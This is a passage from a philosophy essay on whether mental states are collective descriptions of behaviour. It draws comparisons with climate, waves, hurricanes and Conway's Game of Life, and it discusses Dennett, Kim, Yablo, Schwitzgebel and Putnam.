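The average depends on the days and has no influence on them. If that one day had reached only 30 °C, the average for any 30 Julys (930 days) that include it would be about 0.01 °C lower, but there is no way to change the average first and let the days follow. When window frames rot, the rain on them is the cause, although people do say that a damp climate rotted them. If Ann's anger is like climate in this sense, it cannot have made her slam the door.

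Climate is still a good basis for prediction. Someone packing for London next July should expect about 24 °C, because most of what made past Julys mild will still be there. Revelle, who compares emotions with weather and personality with climate, notes that American cities differ in their average temperature and in how much it varies over the year. Honolulu is warm all year, while Minneapolis has hot summers and bitter winters. He suggests latitude and closeness to a large body of water as causes. So we can use the statistics to predict weather that latitude and the sea help to produce. If John scowls at eight insults in ten and his sister at one in ten, those figures will help us predict what each does next. We would also want to know what causes the difference between them, as latitude helps to cause the difference between cities.

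Summaries like this can be predictable even when the details are not. According to the IPCC's glossary, tiny changes in the starting state of a chaotic system, such as the climate system, can lead to large differences later. This limits how well anyone can predict the system's state on a particular date, although its statistics may still be predictable. Similarly, perhaps nobody could predict that Ann will lose her temper next Thursday, but someone who knows her well might make a good guess at how often she will this year.

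### Disputes about what a climate is

The comparison with climate would most help defenders of the collective view if climate were clearly just a summary, but climate scientists and philosophers disagree about whether it is. *When Does Weather Become Climate?*, in the earth-science magazine Eos, treats both of the IPCC's senses as valid versions of one concept. Frigg and colleagues find both vague.

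The most direct way to make the narrow sense precise is to define a place's climate over some period as the actual distribution of its weather in that period. Frigg and colleagues object that a meteorite could hit the Earth halfway through the period and make the planet much colder. Suppose the temperature averages 15 °C for the fifteen years before the impact and 5 °C for the fifteen years after it. The 30-year average is 10 °C, which describes neither half, but the definition still allows us to call it the climate.

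They prefer a definition that Charlotte Werndl, one of the three, had proposed earlier in *On Defining Climate and Climate Change* (2014). Werndl requires, among other things, that a definition classify different climates correctly and not depend on what we happen to know. She defines a climate as the distribution of weather under one regime of external conditions, such as sunlight and volcanic activity. Roughly, the conditions count as one regime if their average stays about the same throughout the period. On this definition, the meteorite divides the record into two climates.

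A similar problem affects the view that a mental word describes a pattern of behaviour over years. Suppose Ann is calm until a head injury at forty, and quick-tempered afterwards. A summary of her whole adult life would describe her as moderately irritable, which she never was. To divide her life in the right place, we would have to know about the injury or at least notice the change in her conduct. The pattern may still consist only of behaviour, but we have a reason to look at causes if we want to pick out the right one.

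Scientists who make predictions often use "climate" differently. They run a climate model many times, starting from all the states of the world that today's measurements allow, and call the spread of results for a future date the climate at that date. This resembles Singer's idea that our belief in a mind is an expectation of probable behaviour. Frigg and colleagues point out that climate ought to be independent of our knowledge, whereas better thermometers would narrow this spread. Singer's idea has a similar weakness. If Ann's mind were literally an expectation, it would be different for her brother, who knows her well, and for the neighbour. A follower of Singer can avoid this by talking about what Ann would do, whatever anyone expects.

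Some researchers think that statistics are not enough to define climate. Katzav and Parker (2018), in *Issues in the theoretical foundations of climate science*, discuss a proposal to include its physical drivers, such as deep ocean currents and energy from the sun. They see an advantage in this because two climates with very similar weather but different underlying processes will change in different ways. Similarly, one woman may be irritable because of her job and another because of an overactive thyroid. Their outbursts may follow the same pattern for a year, but treating the thyroid would calm only the second woman.

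Ryle could reply that the two women had different dispositions all along, since only one of them would have calmed down if given the treatment. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't fit the comparison with climate. London's climate in the narrow sense is a record of weather that has occurred, and doesn't include what the weather would be if the Atlantic currents changed. The comparison therefore suits Rachlin, who identifies mental states with patterns of actual behaviour, better than Ryle.

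In *What is the climate?*, the physicist Shaun Lovejoy calls the idea that climate is long-term average weather "untenable", partly because the choice of averaging period is subjective and partly because new sources of slow variation come to dominate over long enough times. By his account, fluctuations in the atmosphere grow with the length of time considered up to about 10 days, then shrink until somewhere between 10 and 30 years. Lovejoy and Daniel Schertzer have argued elsewhere that climate has its own laws, different in kind from those of weather. Katzav and Parker reply that one could accept this and still define climate by its statistics. They also think there might be a practical case for using a 30-year period, because policymakers care about periods of that length.

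Another way of modelling climate, which Katzav and Parker trace to a 1976 paper by Klaus Hasselmann, uses an equation that describes slow climate processes and treats the weather as fast, random pushes on them. In such a model "climate" refers to something the weather acts on, such as the temperature of an ocean, rather than to an average. A mood might similarly be a slowly changing state of Ann that each annoyance pushes up a little. That would make it a hypothetical construct, like the electron.

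An essay in the magazine The Philosopher criticises the IPCC's definition of climate for leaving out how people experience a climate. That is true, but the definition can leave this experience to another subject, because it is London's residents who feel the heat, not London. An account of Ann's anger cannot leave out her experience so easily, because she is the one who feels the anger.

### Waves

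When a wave crosses a pond, a leaf on the surface rises and falls and ends up roughly where it started, because the water does not travel with the wave. A wave is a moving disturbance, made of different water at each moment.

The speed of a wave that is much longer than the water is deep depends only on the depth h and the strength of gravity g:

speed = √(g × h)

To see why, suppose an observer keeps pace with a low crest of height a in water of depth h. To this observer, the crest stands still and the water streams past at the wave's speed, c. The water is slightly deeper under the crest, so the same flow gets through at a slightly lower speed, c − u, where u is about c × a/h. The water slows because it is climbing, like a ball rolling up a bump, and this gives c × u ≈ g × a. Combining these results gives c² = g × h.

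A tsunami is a series of waves, usually set off by an undersea earthquake. Its crests are often more than a hundred kilometres apart, so even the open ocean counts as shallow. In water 4,000 m deep, it travels at √(9.81 × 4,000), or about 198 m/s (713 km/h), which gives people on a coast 7,000 km away nearly ten hours' warning. In water 10 m deep near the shore, it slows to about 36 km/h.

The water hardly moves. If the crest in mid-ocean is half a metre high, the formula for u gives a top speed of about 2.5 cm a second. With crests fifteen minutes apart, each bit of water sways back and forth over about seven metres while the wave crosses the ocean. The density of the liquid doesn't appear in the formula, because a heavier liquid is harder to move but gravity pulls on it harder in the same proportion, so the wave would travel just as fast across an ocean of mercury.

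The wave is probably the most encouraging comparison for someone who thinks the mind is a pattern. A wave is real and can drown people, and scientists can predict when it will arrive without knowing anything about particular drops of water, yet nobody thinks it is something immaterial. But such a wave needs a medium, which could be mercury instead of water but could not be empty space. The comparison therefore raises the question of what the mind's medium is.

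Behaviour seems to correspond to the wave's movement and not, as one answer has it, to the water. The water is there before the wave arrives and after it has gone, whereas Ann's shouts did not exist before her anger, and they come and go as crests do.

The brain fits better in this respect, since it is still there during dreamless sleep. An anonymous blog essay, *Mind As Brain Process*, calls the brain the "material medium" of the mind and says that thinking is a function of the brain as digestion is a function of the gut. It adds that the brain alone is not enough, because its workings are adapted to the rest of the body and to other people. If the brain is the medium, "mind" could still be a collective description, but of brain activity. This would change the view considerably, because we might then discover that Ann was angry by examining her brain, even if her conduct gave no sign of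 it.

Ryle's comparison with a ship suggests a third answer, that the whole person is nervous or gloomy just as the whole ship rolls. On this view the medium is Ann herself, who exists whether or not she is angry, and her anger is a way she acts and is ready to act. This seems to me too simple to settle the question, because an engineer can also explain a ship's rolling partly by the shape of its hull.

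The comparison with waves fails in other ways. Two sets of ripples can pass through each other unchanged, whereas moods, as Ryle noticed, tend to exclude one another. Waves also move from one stretch of water to the next, but a person's anger does not leave them and travel elsewhere.

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks the mind is more like the water than the wave. His *Objectifying the Fluid Mind* argues that people describe the mind in terms borrowed from solid objects, for example when they talk about its corners or call memory a storehouse. He proposes that the mind is a fluid in the broad sense that it flows, changes and has no fixed shape. He even writes that it obeys the laws of fluids, though he admits that the idea is highly speculative and that the brain does not work by fluid mechanics. Those laws relate quantities such as pressure, density and speed of flow, and he does not say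 what any of these would be in a mind. MacCorquodale and Meehl made much the same complaint about libido. Calling the mind a fluid also does not rule out that it is a thing, since the water in a bucket is as much a thing as the bucket.

### The ocean in the Lankavatara Sutra

Buddhists compared the mind to an ocean with waves long before any of these writers. The comparison appears in the *Lankavatara Sutra*, a scripture of Mahayana Buddhism, the branch that spread to China and Japan. According to *An Introduction to the Study of the Lankavatara Sutra*, translators made four Chinese versions of it between about AD 420 and 704, and three survive.

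In Suzuki's 1932 translation of the *Lankavatara Sutra*, the Buddha comes out of the sea-serpent king's palace after preaching there for seven days. He looks at the waves and at the agitated minds of the crowd, and thinks of the ocean of the *alayavijnana*. This is roughly "storehouse consciousness", a deeper mind beneath ordinary awareness. The waves are the *vijnanas*, the forms of consciousness that evolve from it, such as seeing and hearing. The wind that stirs them is "objectivity", or the objects that people perceive. A verse in a later chapter describes the ocean as always stirred by this wind and "dancing" with its waves.

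In the simile, both the waves and the ocean are mental, so the medium is neither behaviour nor the brain. A perception is not separate from the deeper mind, just as a wave is not separate from the sea, but the deeper mind is not a summary of what people do. The text is therefore closer to Hume than to Ryle. Like Hume, it rejects a permanent self that owns the perceptions. A voice from the sky warns the Buddha's host, the demon king Ravana, not to cherish the notion of "self-substance". But Hume found only perceptions when he looked into himself, so his account has nothing that corresponds to the ocean.

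The simile has a practical aim. After Ravana realises that the world is nothing but his own mind, the voice tells him that the Mahayana discipline lets a person turn away from the waves. But if the whole world is mind, the wind is mind too, whereas the wind that stirs a real sea comes from outside it. Someone could accept this picture without thinking that water is evidence for it. The simile does show that comparing thoughts to waves does not commit anyone to the collective view.

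### Storms

A storm moves air from one place to another, unlike a wave, and lasts longer than the weather of a single moment. A hurricane forms over warm sea. Damp air flows inward near the surface, rises around the centre and cools, and its water vapour condenses into cloud and rain. Condensation releases heat, which makes the air lighter and lowers the pressure at the surface, drawing in more damp air. The risen air spreads outwards at the top and leaves. After a week the hurricane may contain almost none of the air it started with. If it moves over land or cold water, it loses its supply of heat and moisture and dies down.

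A hurricane consists only of air, water and their movements, but it can wreck a town. When wind blows straight at a surface, the pressure is about half the air's density times the square of the wind's speed. For a wind of 50 m/s (180 km/h), this is ½ × 1.2 × 50², or 1,500 pascals. On a garage door of five square metres, that is equivalent to a weight of about three-quarters of a tonne. The same air at rest would not rattle the door. So a thing can be nothing over and above its parts and still have effects that those parts would not have if they were arranged differently. People who conclude that anger does nothing because it is nothing over and above what Ann does are making the wrong comparison, since they are treating anger as an average.

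Some emotions do keep themselves going in a similar way. Ann snaps at her brother, he answers back, and his answer gives her something new to be angry about. By supper they may be quarrelling about matters neither had in mind at the start. But this describes a quarrel better than it describes anger, because Ann can stay angry for an hour on the bus with nobody to answer her. Something must still be going on in that hour, or at least still be true of her. She might be silently rehearsing what she should have said.

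McGinn, in *Ontology of Mind*, objects to calling anything mental a "process" or an "event". His dictionary defines a process as a series of steps towards a particular end, and an event as something that takes place, especially a public or social occasion. He thinks that remembering a name fits neither definition, and that philosophers borrowed both words because they had nothing better. But a hurricane is not a series of steps towards an end either, and meteorologists call it a process without confusing anyone. McGinn has a stronger case when he asks what justifies extending these words to the mind. Meteorologists can justify calling a storm a process by pointing to the air, the heat and the loop that connects them. Anyone who calls anger a storm-like process needs to identify its parts too, and if those turn out to be events in the brain, anger will no longer be a collective description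 of behaviour.

A storm's effects also depend on its being made of real air and water. The philosopher John Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm does not get anyone wet.

The force that breaks the garage door comes entirely from moving air. In principle, an engineer could list every collision between an air molecule and the door. It is less clear whether someone who had read that list would learn anything more from being told that a hurricane broke the door. The same question arises about the kitchen door and Ann's anger.

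## Whether a pattern can explain what its parts do

Suppose the neighbour hears a bang, and somebody tells him that Ann slammed the door because she was angry. If her anger consists of the slam, the shouting and the rest of what she does that evening, the explanation seems to be that she slammed the door because she slammed the door and did some other things. Molière made fun of explanations like this in *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), where a candidate for a medical degree says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to put people to sleep.

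The candidate's answer does tell us something, since it implies that the patient didn't doze off because of a warm room or a heavy dinner, and that opium would probably have the same effect on someone else. The answer is comic because the doctors took all that for granted and wanted to know what it is about opium that has this effect. A modern candidate could say that the morphine in it binds to certain receptors on nerve cells. The same explanation can therefore be uninformative to one listener and useful to another. Ann's brother, who was in the kitchen, learns nothing from the explanation of the bang, but if the neighbour had blamed a draught, he learns that he was wrong and that Ann is less likely to do him a favour this evening.

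### Brittle glass and rubber bands

Ryle's comparison of vanity with brittleness suggests a general answer to the charge that a pattern cannot explain its own parts. When we say a pane of glass broke because it was brittle, we imply that a light knock was enough and that a steel sheet would have survived it. We can learn something about one part of a pattern because the pattern also includes others. But if our only reason for calling the pane brittle were that it had just broken, our explanation would be as empty as that of Molière's doctors. Likewise, anyone who says Ann slammed the door because she was angry needs evidence of her anger apart from the slam.

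Some philosophers want more than this from an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* describes fragility as something a glass vase really does seem to share with china cups and ancient manuscripts. The property is odd, though, because it concerns only what would happen in conditions that may never occur. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong argued in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968) that if a statement about what an object would do is true, something about the object now must make it true.

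Armstrong's example was a rubber band that stretches an inch when someone pulls it with a certain force on Monday, and does so again on Wednesday. Nobody pulls it on Tuesday, but we believe that it would have stretched then too if someone had pulled it the same way. Armstrong thought this belief was reasonable only because the band has a lasting internal structure, which it kept on Tuesday. He identified the band's elasticity with that structure, so he counted elasticity among the causes of the stretching. Similarly, he held that a mental state is a state of a person that tends to produce certain behaviour, and he expected science to find that it is a state of the brain.

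This argument explains what makes it true that Ann, on the bus, would snap if somebody jostled her. It is persuasive for rubber, and it seems right that something in Ann must make the difference too. But it does not show that this something is a single state, or that John's anger involves the same kind of state. Glass, china and old paper break for different reasons, so the fragility they share cannot be identical with any one of their structures.

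### Bars and gliders

Daniel Dennett doubted that an orderly pattern in what people do needs an equally orderly state behind it. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) begins with simpler patterns, such as a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. In each row, ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, so the picture shows thick vertical bars. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, or yes-or-no answers, but the description "ten black, ten white, and so on" is much shorter.

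Dennett also printed versions in which random noise had spoiled some of the dots. The sender then has to add a list of exceptions. If each dot has a chance p of being the wrong colour, information theory gives the average length of the shortest possible list:

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)] bits

In a 900-dot picture of bars, listing the wrong dots takes about 73 bits if one dot in a hundred is wrong, and about 730 if one in four is. If half the dots are wrong, the list takes all 900 bits, so describing the bars saves nothing. By Dennett's definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can find it. A real pattern can therefore have many exceptions, just as Ann may be angry even though she is polite to the postman.

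Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. At each step, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, it will be on. Otherwise it will be off. This is the only rule, and it determines everything that happens on the grid.

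One arrangement of five cells is called a glider. Here it is over four steps, with # for a cell that is on:

```
step 0   step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4
. # . .  . . . .  . . . .  . . . .  . . . .
. . # .  # . # .  . . # .  . # . .  . . # .
# # # .  . # # .  # . # .  . . # #  . . . #
. . . .  . # . .  . # # .  . # # .  . # # #
```

At step 4 the glider has its original shape again, one cell lower and one cell further to the right. For step 4,000, we can divide by four to find that it will have moved 1,000 cells down and 1,000 to the right. With Conway's rule we would have to count neighbours about 100,000 times, even if we checked only the 25 cells in and around the glider at each step. Both methods give the same answer as long as nothing gets in the glider's way.

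In one sense a glider does not move, since the cells stay in place and only switch on and off. *Realism*, a chapter of a Runestone Academy online textbook, notes that a glider is made of different cells from one moment to the next, but that the parts of hurricanes and people change too.

The rule about gliders follows from Conway's rule, so someone who knows only Conway's rule can work out everything a glider will do. This includes the exceptions to the glider rule, such as when a glider meets an "eater", an arrangement of cells that destroys the glider in four steps and then repairs itself. The glider is therefore not something extra added to the cells. Gliders are still useful to know about, because "a glider arrived" is a much shorter explanation of why a distant cell came on than 4,000 steps of counting.

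Recognising larger patterns saves more calculation. Streams of gliders can carry signals, and one could in principle build a general-purpose computer on the grid out of gliders, eaters and similar parts. Dennett cites the science writer William Poundstone's estimate that a machine containing such a computer and able to copy itself would need about ten trillion cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across. Such a computer could play chess, and somebody who knew this could often guess its next move by looking for a good one, and so predict the state of trillions of cells without counting any neighbours.

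### Beliefs as real patterns

Dennett thinks we do the same with people. If someone throws a brick at Ann, we expect her to duck, because we suppose she sees it and doesn't want to be hit. Nobody could make that prediction by tracing the light from the brick to her eyes and the signals from there to her muscles. Dennett holds that beliefs are real because talk about them captures a pattern of this kind.

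This leads to interpretationism, the view that a system has a belief if its behaviour is well predicted by supposing that it is rational and has that belief. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Dennett's remark that such a system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". The paper also discusses the worry that this makes thermometers believers, since one could predict a thermometer's reading by supposing that it believes the room is warm and wants to report this. Dennett replies that talk of beliefs has to explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does, and we already understand thermometers well enough from how mercury expands.

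Interpretationists disagree about which facts an interpreter may use. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts Donald Davidson, who allowed only facts about behaviour, with David Lewis, who allowed every physical fact about the person, including facts about the brain. Only Davidson's version makes beliefs purely a pattern in behaviour.

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who thought that the brain contains something like written sentences, held that the pattern we see in people's behaviour must come from a matching pattern of structures in the brain, and that mistakes and accidents partly hide this underlying pattern. Some patterns do arise this way. A computer made Dennett's bars by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones and then adding noise. But Dennett also made very similar bars by scattering dots so that they clustered around five vertical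 lines, then repeatedly placing a small window at random on the blurred picture and changing every dot in the window to the majority colour. This sharpened the edges, although no step involved drawing a bar. Dennett suggests that beliefs may similarly look sharper than they are because people have to express them in separate words.

This is a good argument against inferring sentences in the brain merely from orderly behaviour, but it does not show that there are none.

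Suppose Brown and Jones each have a theory of what Ella believes and wants. The theories mostly agree but sometimes give different predictions, such as whether she will order the steak or the lobster. Each is right about equally often, and neither man can improve his theory. Dennett accepts that there may then be no further fact about what Ella really believes. On his view both patterns are real, and each man treats as noise some of what the other counts as pattern. To someone who thinks beliefs are inner states, this comes close to proving Dennett wrong. It is easier to accept if beliefs are summaries, since two summaries of the same weather can both be good.

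A real pattern need not be a cause, however. A falling barometer helps us predict a storm without helping to bring it about.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim, a Korean-born American philosopher, developed an argument that mental states do no causal work unless they are identical with physical states. Applied to Ann, it has five premises:

1. Ann's anger is not identical with any physical state of hers. (Many philosophers accept this because people in different brain states can all be angry.)
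2. Her anger depends on her physical state, so nobody could be in exactly that state without being angry.
3. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Since the slam is a physical event, some physical state of Ann's, in those surroundings, was enough to bring it about.
4. An event does not have two separate sufficient causes, except in unusual cases, such as when two bullets hit a man's heart at the same moment.
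5. The slam is not one of these unusual cases.

It follows that Ann's anger did not cause the slam. Yablo, in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, illustrates the idea behind the fourth premise with a scene from Ray Bradbury's novel *Dandelion Wine*. A twelve-year-old boy stands in his grandparents' cupola at dawn, pointing and giving orders, and windows light up, clocks strike and the sun rises. All of this would have happened without his orders, so they caused none of it.

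Because of the second premise, the same problem arises even if we give up the claim that anger moves Ann's arm and say only that her anger at six o'clock helped to cause her anger at seven. Her anger at seven depends on her physical state at seven. Kim argued that her earlier anger could cause the later anger only by causing that physical state, which already has a sufficient physical cause.

Critics objected that the same reasoning would mean hurricanes and rivers cause nothing, because they depend on molecules. Kim replied that a whole can have powers that none of its parts has. A ten-kilogram table, for example, can crush things that none of its molecules could. His argument is about two properties of the same thing, such as Ann's anger and the state of her brain. It does not rule out the hurricane breaking the garage door, because the hurricane simply is air moving in a certain arrangement,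 and for the same reason it does not rule out gliders having effects.

Followers of Ryle and Rachlin might not be troubled by Kim's conclusion. Ryle denied that "he boasted from vanity" reports a cause. For Rachlin, the slam is part of the anger, and a whole does not cause its own parts. Kim's argument is a problem for anyone who thinks that anger is a disposition distinct from any brain state and that it also moves Ann's arm.

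Kim's own solution was to deny the first premise where possible. He thought a belief or a desire is whatever state plays a certain causal role, so in each kind of creature we can identify it with the physical state that plays that role. He did not think this would work for the way pain feels.

### Replies to Kim

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit accepted in 1990 that only the lower-level state strictly produces the effect, but argued that the higher-level state can still help explain it. Their example was a sealed glass flask of water that cracks when the water boils. Particular molecules break the glass by hitting it at a particular spot. The temperature hits nothing, but it makes it practically certain that some molecules will hit hard enough, and if those had missed, others would have broken the glass. At 100 °C, about 3 × 10²³ molecules of steam hit each square centimetre of glass every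 second. Jackson and Pettit said that the temperature "programs for" the crack, just as a computer program ensures a result without itself moving any electrons.

A gardener's belief that rain is coming could explain in this way why he leaves the watering can in the shed. Anyone who believed this and wanted the flowers to live would probably have left the can there, whatever the exact firing of their nerve cells. From the explanation we learn that small differences in his nerve signals would not have mattered, which would not be obvious from a complete record of them.

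The example is especially useful for the collective view because temperature is a kind of average, which depends on the energy of the molecules' random movements. So an average over molecules can explain something the molecules do. But it explains only why some molecules or other broke the flask, not why these particular ones did. Similarly, "she is angry" may explain why Ann did something of the sort before supper without explaining why she slammed the kitchen door at ten past six. Jackson and Pettit also assume that the temperature was high before the flask cracked. An average of Ann's behaviour that includes the slam cannot explain the slam in this way, although her state beforehand could.

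Yablo gives anger a bigger role. Being crimson is a way of being red, so a patch's redness does not compete with its crimson colour, any more than a part competes with the whole that contains it. He thinks a mental state is related to its underlying brain state as red is to crimson. If so, the brain state can be enough to produce the slam without making the anger irrelevant.

Yablo also argues that the mental state is often a better candidate for the cause than the brain state. A cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that it includes enough to produce the effect and no unnecessary detail. Suppose a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson patch. It would have pecked at a scarlet one too, so the cause of the peck is that the patch was red, and the particular shade made no difference. Yablo borrows another example from Quine, in which a cat jumps onto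 a roof because it wants to get there. Many different brain states would count as wanting to get onto that roof, and no manageable anatomical description would cover exactly those states. If the cat would have jumped in any of them, its desire is more proportional to the jump than its brain state is.

Proportionality can't be the only requirement for being a cause. If the pigeon also pecks whenever somebody taps the cage, then "the patch was red or somebody tapped the cage" fits its pecking better than "the patch was red" does, but nobody would call the longer description the cause. The reply also depends on whether being in a certain brain state is one way of being angry, as crimson is one way of being red. That is plausible if anger is a disposition, but not if it is an average of what Ann does over the evening, because being in a brain state is not a way of slamming doors.

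Another way to test for a cause is to change one thing and see whether another changes. The philosopher James Woodward has developed this idea into a general theory of causal explanation, and Dennett relies on something similar when he argues that beliefs have effects. He imagines a restaurant with a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer people would come to believe that lunch was free. Changing the colour of the letters would affect the size of the crowd much less than changing what passers-by take the sign to mean.

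Researchers have done this with real beliefs. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, smokers' cravings depend more on whether they believe a cigarette contains nicotine than on whether it does. This is good evidence that beliefs affect what happens next.

A follower of Kim will object that the experimenters also changed the smokers' brains. They did, but nobody can heat water without changing how its molecules move, and we still say that heating it cracked the flask. The test does rule out some supposed causes. If we shift a July average by changing one day's temperature, we have no reason to expect the other days to change too. If Ann's brother apologises at half past six and she slams no more doors, her anger, unlike the July average, passes the test. But the test doesn't establish whether the apology changed a brain state, a stored thought or a disposition, or whether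 someone who already knew about the insult and the apology would predict Ann's behaviour any better by referring to her anger. Researchers have tried to settle this last question with animals.

### Dispositions or stored representations

Philosophers now argue about the collective view mostly in connection with belief. The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a descendant of Ryle's view. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000), he says that to believe there is beer in the fridge is to match well enough the set of dispositions that people associate with that belief. The believer tends to look in the fridge when she wants a beer, to offer one to a thirsty guest, to be surprised if she finds none, and to conclude that there is beer in the house. Schwitzgebel gives her surprise and her conclusions the same importance as her outward behaviour, so this is a collective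 description of more than behaviour.

His opponents are representationalists. They think that someone who believes there is beer in the fridge has a representation with that content in her mind, perhaps something like a sentence, and can retrieve it when she needs it.

Schwitzgebel's main argument is that believing is often a matter of degree. In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, Schwitzgebel (2022) recalls slowly forgetting the surname of his college roommate's best friend. At first he could recall it, later he could only pick it out from a list, and eventually he lost it altogether, but there was no moment at which the belief disappeared. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, Schwitzgebel (2012) discusses Juliet, a white professor who sincerely says that people of all races are equally beautiful, but whose quickest and most spontaneous admiration goes to white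 people. He asks whether she finds all races equally beautiful and answers "kind of". He thinks that once we have described what she tends to do and feel in various situations, there is nothing left to discover about her attitude.

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum (2017) disagree. In *Against dispositionalism*, they suggest that people like Juliet have two contradictory beliefs in separate stores, one feeding what they say and plan and the other feeding their quick reactions. Similarly, a person who can recognise a name but not recall it may still have the whole representation and only have trouble retrieving it. This is more than a different way of describing the same facts, because it implies that memory tests could show whether the name was still there.

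They also argue that dispositions cannot cause behaviour as beliefs do. A glass does not break just because it is fragile; something has to hit it. They ask dispositionalists who say that the underlying state is the cause to specify what that state is. They think that no single kind of brain state goes with a given belief, and that a long list of unrelated states could not produce reliable behaviour. If the underlying state is psychological, they think it must be a representation, in which case the representationalist was right.

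The first part of this dilemma seems weaker than the second. Many different structures make things fragile, yet fragile things break reliably. Learning could explain why many unrelated brain states would all send people to the fridge for beer, which would otherwise be a strange coincidence. People who look in the wrong place try somewhere else. Dennett makes a similar point about birds' wings, which fit the principles of aerodynamics although the bird contains no statement of those principles.

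Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's best evidence comes from experiments in which the form of a thought matters. In work that Jerome Bruner and colleagues published in 1956, people asked to pick out the spades and clubs from a pack of cards were much faster, and made fewer mistakes, than people asked to pick out the cards that were not diamonds and not hearts. These are the same cards, so in a sense both groups were disposed to pick out the same things. A representationalist can explain the difference by saying that the second group's instruction contains two negations, which take time to apply. A dispositionalist can say that one group was disposed to sort quickly and the other slowly, but this is the dormitive virtue again, because it only restates what the experimenters had observed.

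In another experiment, people read the sentence "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". When the experimenters flashed a 3 too briefly to be noticed, people responded faster to an 8. Flashing an 8 did not make them respond faster to a 3. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that the mind draws inferences automatically from the form of its representations.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also rely on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having conflicting beliefs. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people turn knobs for a long time, for no purpose, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next person that it was fun. Those paid $1 later said they had liked the task more than those paid $20 did. The usual explanation is that $20 gave people a good excuse for lying, while those paid $1 felt uneasy about the lie and came to believe it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat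 such changes as evidence that beliefs are inner states with laws of their own.

This evidence is weaker than it was when they wrote. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues tested a related prediction, central to dissonance theory, that people change their attitudes more when they feel free to refuse. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, nearly 4,900 people took part, in 39 laboratories. Most of the laboratories had students write in favour of higher tuition fees. These students changed their minds more than students who wrote about something neutral, which is consistent with dissonance theory, but those who had a choice changed no more than those who did not. The study did not repeat the experiment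 with the $1 and $20 payments.

Schwitzgebel can accept the results with cards and numbers, because he doesn't deny that people have representations, only that believing something consists in having one. He compares his opponents to someone who insists that every extravert must have an internal switch set to "E", because otherwise nothing inside would explain why extraverts enjoy parties. Something inside does explain it, but it need not be a state that corresponds to the word "extravert". Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, also asks which representation is supposed to cause the behaviour. When a woman gets up for a beer, the cause might be a representation that there is beer in the fridge, that there are bottles in the fridge door, or that there are at least three cans of a certain brand where her roommate usually puts them. He doubts that there is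 a fact about exactly which one it was.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer the charge of a cartoon switch by saying that we should take belief to be whatever figures in the best explanation of the evidence. The card experiment supports their view in the case of an instruction that someone has just heard and is trying to follow. But it is much weaker evidence about long-standing attitudes, such as regarding one's colleagues as talented, which perhaps no single sentence can capture.

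Schwitzgebel leaves open whether beliefs cause behaviour. He says that if a vase's fragility causes it to break when someone drops it, then a belief causes people to assert it, and if fragility causes nothing, then everyday talk is mistaken about both. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow that dispositions can help us predict and understand. For example, knowing that someone is conscientious can help us understand why that person has no credit card debt, although they say conscientiousness is not part of the mechanism that produces anyone's behaviour. This is close to what Jackson and Pettit said about the temperature of the water. Both sides therefore agree that a disposition can explain something, but they disagree about whether psychologists studying belief should be satisfied with that kind of explanation.

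The choice affects how psychologists interpret their results. Developmental psychologists disagree about the age at which children learn that an object still exists when it is out of sight. Schwitzgebel points out that if a child simply comes to store this fact, it should happen at a particular age, and a test that gives a different age must be faulty. If the belief is instead a set of dispositions that builds up unevenly, equally good tests should give different ages. But a representationalist who allows separate stores could also expect different ages, since the fact might reach the store that guides a baby's eyes months before it reaches the one that guides the hands. Varying ages therefore count against representationalism only if its defenders say beforehand how many stores there are and what each one controls.

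## Thought experiments in which behaviour and mind come apart

Two wires that carry the same current at every voltage have the same resistance, even if one is copper and the other steel. If "angry" and "in pain" are likewise summary terms for behaviour, two creatures that would behave alike in every situation should not be able to differ mentally. Several philosophers have described imaginary cases in which they do differ, such as a person who has a mental state but never shows it, or a machine that behaves as if it had a mind but has none.

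### People who never show pain

In *Brains and Behavior* (1965), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked what was left of logical behaviourism. When he first presented the paper in 1961, hardly anyone still believed that statements about pain translate into statements about behaviour. But many philosophers thought the meaning of "pain" guarantees some connection with behaviour, for example that people in pain normally wince or complain. Putnam thought even this was false.

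Putnam's argument relied on a comparison with polio. On his account, "polio" meant the disease that normally produces certain symptoms, not the symptoms themselves. Otherwise, a doctor who saw every symptom in a patient and said "I believe this may not be polio" would have been contradicting himself. Similarly, Putnam took "pain" to mean roughly the feeling that people normally show by wincing or saying "ouch". Because the feeling causes this behaviour, it is not a collection of such behaviour.

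Putnam then imagined a community of "super-spartans". For ideological reasons, the adults have trained themselves over many years to suppress every sign of pain. They don't flinch, sweat or grit their teeth. If they mention that they are in agony, they do so in a pleasant voice. They dislike pain as much as anyone and admit that hiding it takes great effort of will.

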